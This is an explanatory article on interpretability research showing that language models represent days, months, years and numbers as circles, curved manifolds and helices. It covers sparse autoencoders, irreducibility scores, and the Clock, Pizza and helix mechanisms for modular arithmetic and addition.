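# Describing circular, helical and curved representations in language models

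## Activations, directions, features and labels

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers the network computes to try to work out how it arrives at its predictions. Much of their work treats each concept as a single quantity that can be stronger or weaker, and labels it with a short phrase such as "legal clauses". Some concepts do not fit that pattern. Since 2024, researchers have documented language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, numbers on a helix, and the position of a word in a line of text on a rippling curve. A short phrase can name the subject of such a shape, but it is harder to tell whether it can also convey the shape and how the model uses it. Asking that question precisely requires some vocabulary.

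### From text to points in space

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an integer. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) stresses that the model receives only these integers, not letters, so it must learn even the length of a word from scratch.

For each integer, the model looks up a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. Each part adds its output to the token's list rather than replacing it, so the list is a running total across the layers, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next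 token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B, a later open model. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Distance, angle and straightness keep their ordinary meaning in such a space, even though nobody can picture it, so we can describe activations as points and a change to an activation as a movement.

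### One concept, one direction

A direction is a line through activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives a single number. In its simple form, the linear representation hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction and that the number along it is the concept's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version now in common use. It calls a property of the input a feature, gives each feature *i* a direction *W*ᵢ, and writes an activation as the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at that token.

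Elhage and colleagues also showed, in small networks, that a model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. This is called superposition. The slight overlap between directions causes interference, which stays tolerable as long as any given text involves only a few of the features.

Word vectors from the 2010s already had meaningful directions. For example, the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". But these regularities were inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites one popular set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. Interventions provide better evidence that directions are meaningful. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate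 Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its strength, the model's output shifted towards the bridge.

The significance of cases like this depends on which hypothesis they are meant to support. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. They list the weekday circle among the counterexamples to the strong form, which is easy to refute. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models.

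A circle is a milder departure than the word "counterexample" suggests. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that the 2022 definition had combined. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circular feature violates the first claim but can satisfy the second. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept this distinction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which reported the weekday circle. Their circles lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space, but that part has more than one dimension.

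### Where features and labels come from

Nothing in a trained model marks which directions matter. Single neurons are a poor guide, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual tool for finding these directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large learned set. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many directions at once. Each learned direction is a candidate feature, and its strength is zero on most tokens.

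By mid-2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million features, too many for people to read through. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* addresses this problem with an open pipeline for interpreting features automatically. In the standard method, a program collects the excerpts of text on which a feature is most active, and a second language model, the explainer, writes down what they seem to have in common. This description becomes the feature's label, for instance "references to the 1980s". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the method's spread from a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

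A label can only contain information that was available to the explainer. In this recipe, the explainer receives text and how strongly the feature responded to it, but not the feature's direction or how that direction lies relative to others. Feldhus and Kopf add that explainers tend to write overly broad summaries, which would be most harmful where the differences between neighbouring features carry the information.

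In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations without using features. They train one model to write several paragraphs about a single activation and another to rebuild the activation from that text. An equation, a piece of code or a plot can also describe a feature.

### Shapes, and the tools for finding them

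A subspace is a flat part of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole. The plane that contains a circle is a two-dimensional subspace, even when the activation space has 768 dimensions.

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface on which a feature's values lie. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) defines it by mapping each value a concept can have, such as each moment between 1950 and 2020, to a point in activation space. Different values map to different points, and the point moves without jumps as the value changes. Together, these points form the manifold, which is a curve if the values fill an interval, a loop if they run around a circle, and a sheet if they fill a rectangle. Researchers use the word loosely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this usage "partly convention" and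 "partly hope", since nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

A manifold has an intrinsic dimension and an ambient dimension. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to specify a position on the manifold, and the ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it. A wire that bends and twists through space has intrinsic dimension one, because the distance from one end specifies any position along it, but its ambient dimension is three. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break as a one-dimensional curve that occupies about six dimensions.

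They arrived at six by averaging the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the averages. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the averages.

A probe is a simple predictor, often a linear regression, that researchers fit to read a known quantity off the activations. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one to the character count and got an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. They warn that a linear probe can do well even on a curved representation, because a curve can climb steadily along one direction while it twists through five others. A good probe therefore shows that a quantity can be read along a direction, but not whether the model stores it on a straight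 line.

A poor probe can also mislead. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of games. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The information was in the model throughout, but the first probes used the wrong labels.

Probes and PCA find structure but don't show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on activations. In steering, they change an activation and watch the output. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average "Wednesday" point to the average "Thursday" point, and the probabilities of the model's answers shifted smoothly. In patching, researchers replace an activation with one from another input. Suppose a model completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Wednesday".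 If replacing the activation for "Monday" with the one for "Friday" from a parallel prompt changes the answer to "Sunday", then that activation carries the day the model is counting from.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

In an idealised version of the weekday feature, the days lie on a circle of radius 1. If *k* runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day *k* is at the angle 2π*k*/7 and has coordinates (cos 2π*k*/7, sin 2π*k*/7). Engels and colleagues use the same formula as a template when they look for the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The starting day and the direction around the circle are conventions.

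| Day | *k* | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Reading along a direction at 12.9° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
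| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

All seven points lie at distance 1 from the centre. A token unrelated to weekdays lies at the centre, (0, 0), and one that faintly suggests Thursday might lie halfway out, at (−0.45, 0.22). Distance from the centre therefore measures whether a weekday is present and how strongly, and the angle indicates which one. Each day is 0.87 from each of its two neighbours, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is to Wednesday.

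A single direction separates the days less well. The first coordinate alone picks out Monday, but it gives the same value to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction breaks these ties. The last column of the table uses the tilt that keeps the closest pair of days as far apart as possible. Even then, Monday and Tuesday are only 0.19 apart, less than a quarter of their distance on the circle, so a little noise that would be harmless in the plane is enough to confuse them. The days are also in the wrong order. From highest value to lowest, they run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

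A single direction can still detect a single day. The direction that points at Thursday gives 1.00 for Thursday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a cut-off at 0.8 separates Thursday from the rest. Detecting all seven days this way takes seven directions and seven cut-offs, and a list of these detectors does not show that Thursday is next to Friday.

No direction in the plane can indicate simply that some weekday is present, because the seven weekdays' readings along any such direction add up to zero, so some are always negative. Real activations have a further dimension that can. When Engels and colleagues applied PCA to the weekday feature in GPT-2, the circle showed most clearly in the second and third components. The first was an "intensity" that appeared as the circle's radius, which makes the whole arrangement something like a cone. The reading along the cone's axis rises for every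 weekday alike, and a short label best suits a feature of this kind.

An explainer that read excerpts full of Mondays and Thursdays would very probably write the label "day of the week", which conveys only that a day of the week is present. The model's activations also encode how strongly it is present, which of the seven days it is, the order of the days, and the fact that Monday follows Sunday.

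## What makes a feature multi-dimensional

The weekday plane has two coordinates, so it could contain two one-dimensional features that happen to appear on the same tokens. It could also contain seven detectors, one for each day. To call the circle a single two-dimensional feature, we need a reason to reject both simpler descriptions.

### How a feature can come apart

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that turns some inputs into lists of *d* numbers. The feature is active on those inputs and undefined on the rest. For example, the function that maps each number token to its value is a one-dimensional feature. When *d* is 2, each active token becomes a point in a plane. A large body of text produces a cloud of these points, and the definition depends only on the cloud's shape.

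A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its cloud of points splits the coordinates into two groups, **a** and **b**, that are either separable or a mixture. They are separable if p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**)p(**b**), so knowing **a** gives no information about **b**. They form a mixture if **b** is zero for some share of the points and those points never overlap with the rest, so part of the cloud has fewer dimensions than the whole. The definition allows rotations because the choice of axes is arbitrary, so a cloud that splits along a diagonal is also reducible. A feature is irreducible, and so truly multi-dimensional, if no rotation and shift can split it in this way.

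The paper uses latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair. A place name activates both together, but the paper treats them as independent and so counts them as two features. The example is idealised, since towns are on land and a mid-Pacific longitude has them at only a few latitudes.

Dog breeds are an example of a mixture. Suppose each breed has its own axis, so that a poodle is (1, 0, 0, …) and a beagle is (0, 1, 0, …). The poodle coordinate is zero for every other breed, so the points split into poodles and the rest. Repeating this split for the other breeds leaves a list of yes-or-no features.

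The circle of weekdays does not split well in either way. On a circle of radius 1, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, and rotating the circle does not remove this dependence. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no line contains most of the days. Taken strictly, however, the definition still classes seven exact points as a mixture, because a line can pass through any two of them. Real point clouds are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores.

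The separability index is the lowest mutual information between **a** and **b** over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero for independent quantities. For the seven exact weekday points, if each is equally likely, the mutual information is at least 1.95 bits at every rotation.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line, or around a flat sheet when there are more dimensions. The band extends on each side by ε times the points' typical distance from the line, with ε set to 0.1. The best band for the seven exact weekdays contains two of them, or 29%. For seven dog breeds, the sheet where the poodle coordinate is zero contains six, or 86%. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

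Both scores are purely statistical. For example, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud counts as separable even if a model always uses its coordinates together, because some rotation makes the coordinates independent.

### Searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find clouds worth scoring. An SAE could reconstruct every point on a circle from two directions, but both would then be active on almost every weekday token, which training penalises. The training loss is lower if the SAE instead learns many directions spread around the circle, which is called tiling. Neighbouring directions point almost the same way, so Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions and treated each group as a candidate feature.

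Engels et al. sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its directions alone, applied PCA, and computed a separability index and a mixture index for the points projected onto successive pairs of components. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found ordered circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the two scores moved the months down to 105th.

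The search found fewer clear examples in Mistral 7B. Its SAE at layer 8 had 65,536 directions, too many for the same clustering method, so the authors linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and dropped the weak links. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters and recognised only the days and the months as clearly irreducible.

The search found only five circles in some 2,500 inspected clusters. The researchers could not tell whether they had failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters, whether most such features need more than two dimensions, whether their clustering was too weak, or whether few such features exist. Later evidence suggests that the clustering was at least partly responsible. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences in which a single quantity varied, and found curved arrangements for temperature, age and colour, with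 hue running around a bowl-like surface. They also concluded that similarity between SAE directions may not be enough to find manifolds. However, their sentences could only reveal shapes for the quantities they chose to vary, so the total number of such shapes remains unknown.

### In what sense a circle is linear

An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues started an argument about whether circles refute the linear representation hypothesis. Much of the argument was about what "linear" means, since a circle fits in a plane but not on a line.

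Chris Olah's July 2024 note for Anthropic, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, distinguishes between being one-dimensional and behaving linearly. Linear behaviour means addition and scaling, both of which constrain a feature's geometry. Addition works if the plane that holds one feature is nearly perpendicular to the other features.

With scaling, all the points on a ray from the centre of the weekday circle represent the same day at different strengths. This restricts the shapes a feature can have. If its values lay on a spiral around the centre, one ray could cross two of them, and a strong instance of the inner value would look like a weak instance of the outer one.

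Olah argues that these properties matter much more than one-dimensionality. Linear probes and steering vectors depend on them, and most existing methods would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features. If these properties did not hold, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions such as how to interpret a model's weights.

Each ray is also an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, such as Thursday. Olah therefore describes a multi-dimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. Whether the model has one circle or seven detectors is then partly a choice of description. He suggests continuity as evidence for the circle. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, seven detectors don't capture that intermediate position. Engels and colleagues report a similar effect in Mistral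 7B for days described as "very early" or "very late".

He also asks whether some set of one-dimensional features describes a manifold especially naturally. The curve for release dates that Modell found in Llama 2 7B shows why this is hard to answer. His method describes the curve with a few smooth functions of time, but rotating these functions gives features that roughly separate the decades. The curve is the same either way, but an explainer would label the two sets very differently.

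### Distance as similarity of meaning

Neither Engels and colleagues' two scores nor Olah's two properties require consecutive days to be next to each other on the circle. If a model placed the seven days in a random order, and all seven were equally common, the cloud of points would look the same, so both scores would be unchanged and Olah's properties could still hold.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from meaning and defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. For weekdays, the distance could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the week, so Sunday and Monday are one day apart. A yes-or-no concept is a set with one value, and distances between categories can be measured along a tree.

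Their first hypothesis is that values map to directions continuously and one-to-one, as the definition of a manifold requires. The manifold then has the same topology as the concept, so a cyclic concept has a cyclic manifold. Their second hypothesis is that, for values close in meaning, the cosine similarity of their directions (the cosine of the angle between them) depends only on the distance *d* between the values and falls as *d* grows. They write this similarity as *g*(*d*²), where *g* has a negative slope at zero.

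For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. For a small step of distance *d* in meaning, this is approximately −2*g*′(0)*d*², so the step has length √(−2*g*′(0)) × *d* in activation space. Because the factor √(−2*g*′(0)) is the same everywhere on the manifold, adding up small steps shows that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path in meaning, however much the manifold bends.

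Modell and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 years. In three dimensions the years form an open curve, and their order along it matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances between years did not match the calendar, because recent years were further apart than early ones. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the plain one failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

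In an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors, distances between calendar dates fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97, but distances between colours fitted less well. Both tests used only the first few principal components, and the remaining components contained structure that the simple distances do not explain.

A description of how GPT-2 represents years can therefore be correct at several levels of detail. "Years of the twentieth century" gives the subject, "in calendar order along an open curve" adds the topology, and the logarithmic formula adds the spacing.

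The authors also plotted the Mistral 7B days and months in three dimensions, where both loops bend out of the plane that Engels and colleagues had shown. They suggest that this bending is useful because much of what a layer does is linear. From a gently curved arc, a linear operation can recover little more than the value *z* itself. If the curve also has components that vary as *z*² and *z*³, a linear operation can compute any cubic function of *z*.

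### An activation as a sum of points

A real activation contains many features at once. In the additive mixture of manifolds, which Bhalla and colleagues use as their model, an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds out of a large collection:

*x* = **f**₁(*m*₁) + **f**₂(*m*₂) + …

Here *m*ᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, and **f**ᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. In "a Monday in January", the activation at the last word might be the sum of a point on the week loop, a point on the year loop, and terms for the rest of the context. If every manifold is a single ray, the formula reduces to the sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues adopt the model because they can prove things about it, and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

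Modell and colleagues write each term as a strength multiplied by a vector of length 1, which separates how strongly a weekday is present from which weekday it is. Engels and colleagues place each irreducible feature in its own low-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. They prove that the number of subspaces that can fit still grows exponentially with the size of the activation space, although the number they can guarantee falls quickly as each feature takes up more dimensions.

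The sum does not determine where each manifold is located, because adding a fixed vector to every point of one manifold and subtracting it from every point of another gives the same activations. The location of a circle's centre is therefore partly a convention, and so is interpreting intensity as distance from that centre.

### Why text produces circles

Circles also appear in models far simpler than GPT-2. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word and learn only from how often words appear near each other. Training such a model approximately amounts to finding the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, in a table with one entry for each pair of words:

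*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

*P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. The entry is positive when the two words appear close together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them, so January and February have the same entry as November and December. This property is called translation symmetry, and it means that each row of the month table is the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns that fit such a table are waves around the year, because a shifted wave is still a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. The slowest wave places the months on a circle, giving month *m* the coordinates cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12), multiplied by a constant.

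Faster waves add more coordinates. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows, so the *n*th wave has amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²*n*²), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The slowest wave is the largest, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle, while the faster waves bend it out of the plane. The faster waves may also explain the bends that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B. For years, which do not repeat, a similar derivation gives a rippled open curve. The predicted shapes agreed well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

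The symmetry is only approximate. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, replaced each month-pair entry with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, and still accounted for 87% of the variation in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They also extended the theory from cycles to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, chord statistics stay nearly the same when all chords move up by the same interval, or when an inversion swaps major and minor chords. The theory then predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, which the embeddings closely matched.

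Karkada and colleagues erased all month–month co-occurrences from the co-occurrence table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The months' co-occurrences with other words had preserved the order. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

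The word "May" shows a limit of the theory. In word embeddings it sits out of place among the months because it is also a verb, and it was excluded when computing the plane of the circle. Gemma 2 2B can use context to tell the two meanings apart, and in suitable prompts the months become more circular from layer to layer. The theory cannot explain this process because it describes only fixed word vectors.

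Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also found the month circle, using a different method. They marked which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress each list to 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The network's vectors for the months formed a circle, and so did the month columns of the raw data under PCA.

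In their explanation, overlap between directions can help a network when words occur together, whereas in *Toy Models of Superposition* it mostly causes errors that the network has to suppress. "December" partly overlaps with "Christmas", so its presence helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, and the network does not wrongly reconstruct "Christmas" as well.

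In this account, the circle also depends on the compressed layer having fewer dimensions than there are features. The experiment used twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations and varied the size of that layer. Below six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. From six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, so the circle disappeared. Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't require a shortage of dimensions, because its word vectors learn to reproduce the co-occurrence table itself. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether a circle survives when dimensions are added, and neither set of experiments establishes which account applies to large language models.

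### Circles with and without a use

A circle can also arise because a task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, and showed it each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers were correlated. A circle still appeared, since sines and cosines are useful for adding angles. Accuracy stayed at 94% when they kept only the part of the embeddings that held the sines and cosines, and fell to 3% when they removed that part.

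They call such a feature value-coding because the network calculates with the quantity it represents. A presence-coding feature only indicates that something, such as the word "December", is there, and its position relative to other features reflects correlations in the data. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether the inputs occur together. This test works for clock arithmetic but is much less informative for language models, which process text full of correlated months and also answer questions about the calendar. The correlation explains how a circle could have formed, but does not rule out that the model uses the circle.

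GPT-2 has circular representations of days and months but does not use them for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and it answered 8 of 49 correctly. It answered 10 of 144 similar questions about months correctly. Random guessing among the days or months would average 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 may still use its circles for something else, such as predicting seasonal words. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the position on the circle did change the answers to such arithmetic questions.

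The months lie on a circle in calendar order even in word embeddings that aren't used to answer questions, and this arrangement largely reflects how people write. A claim about what a model does with the circle therefore needs separate evidence from interventions.

Engels and colleagues considered building that evidence into the definition. Under the alternative, a subspace represents something only if replacing the part of one prompt's activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from another prompt always gives the second prompt's result. They chose the statistical definition because the alternative needs a particular set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. A description based on the alternative would also be limited to those prompts. It could specify that a plane holds the starting day in a set of 49 weekday questions, but not what the plane does in other text.

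## Numbers on a helix

Numbers are a good test of how much describing a shape can explain, because a model can calculate with them and researchers can check the calculation. The first detailed accounts came from networks much smaller than language models.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network first memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, and it answered the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

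By then it stored each number *a* mainly as pairs of the form cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Such a pair is a Fourier feature. It places the number on a circle, and *w* sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes, and so how soon the positions repeat. The network used five values of *w*. To add *a* and *b*, it combined their pairs according to two identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

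sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

It then gave each candidate answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On any one circle some wrong answer reached 0.998, so the network added up the scores from all five, and only the correct answer scored high on every circle. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

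*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure the Clock algorithm because adding hours on a clock works the same way. On a clock with ten hours, each hour is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The hour at 180° is 5, the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15.

The identities require the network to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do through attention. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but the second used a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points. On the ten-hour clock, the average of 7 and 8 is at 270°, halfway between them. All pairs whose sum ends in 5 have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can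 get the answer by finding the nearest line, much like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on. This requires absolute values, which simple layers compute easily, rather than products.

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot use a single circle to add two numbers that lie opposite each other. On the ten-hour clock, 2 is opposite 7 and 3 is opposite 8, so both pairs average to the centre, although their sums end in 9 and 1. More generally, the Pizza's score for the correct answer shrinks as the two numbers get further apart around the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, a formula with this shrinkage explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network compensates by combining circles on which different pairs are opposite. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

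Two networks with similar circles therefore seemed to add in different ways. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the neurons after attention in Zhong and colleagues' own two networks. In both, the points filled the same flat disc, which results from adding points on a circle, and they conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in such networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes the two networks' methods as versions of one procedure, which approximately recovers a number from its remainders. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc in a third network, which received the two numbers' vectors side by side rather than summed. So even on their account, a circle in the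 embeddings does not determine how the next layer uses it.

A representation that fits one equation poorly may still fit another simple one. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the wrong choice of waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle.

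### The helix formula

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a similar mechanism in three general-purpose language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They focused most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J, whose MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's.

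Two patterns stood out after GPT-J's first layer. The first principal component of the activations for 0 to 99 rose in a nearly straight line. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period, had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, because it was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10. They then modelled the activation **h** for a number *a* as:

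**h**(*a*) = *C* **B**(*a*)

**B**(*a*) = (*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100))

**B**(*a*) is a list of nine numbers, and the matrix *C* gives each of them its own direction in activation space. Kantamneni and Tegmark found *C* by linear regression, separately for each layer. With a single sine and cosine pair, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, because the pair traces a circle as *a* increases. With four pairs, four circles share one straight axis, and they call the result a generalised helix. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because *a* alone determines the position. Its ambient dimension is at most nine, or eight for whole numbers, because the sine with period 2 is then always zero.

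The circles complement each other. If they all have radius 1, then 14 and 15 are only 0.06 apart on the circle with period 100, but 0.62 apart on the one with period 10 and at opposite points on the one with period 2. The long period gives the rough size of a number and the short ones separate it from its neighbours. This is how 7 + 8 works on each part of the helix:

| Part of the helix | 7 | 8 | Sum | Meaning |
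|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | Last digit is 5 |
| Period 100 | 25.2° | 28.8° | 54° | Last two digits are 15 |
| Linear term | 7 | 8 | 15 | About 15 |

The numbers 15 and 115 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model needs the linear term or a longer period to tell them apart. In GPT-J, many of the neurons that influence the answer raise and lower the scores of candidate numbers with a period of 200, which may serve this purpose.

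Without the circles, a model would have to place numbers extremely precisely along a straight line to add them correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with a nearly perfect R² of 0.997. Yet adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

### How well the helix fits

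Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by patching it in. For example, if the model was computing 30 + 8, they replaced its activation for 30 with the activation that the helix formula gives for 7, and measured how much the score of "15" rose. For comparison, they patched in the real activation for 7, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a ninth-degree polynomial. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the average rise for GPT-J at the layer where each method worked best, as a percentage of the rise from the real activation. A value above 100% means the substitute raised the score more than the real activation did.

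| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| *a* modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation, compared with 74% for PCA, even though the helix has to follow a fixed formula and PCA can use whichever nine directions vary most. The circles alone recovered 82%, so the linear term adds little. The helix also did better than PCA on numbers left out of the fitting. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, patching had no effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from GPT-J damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

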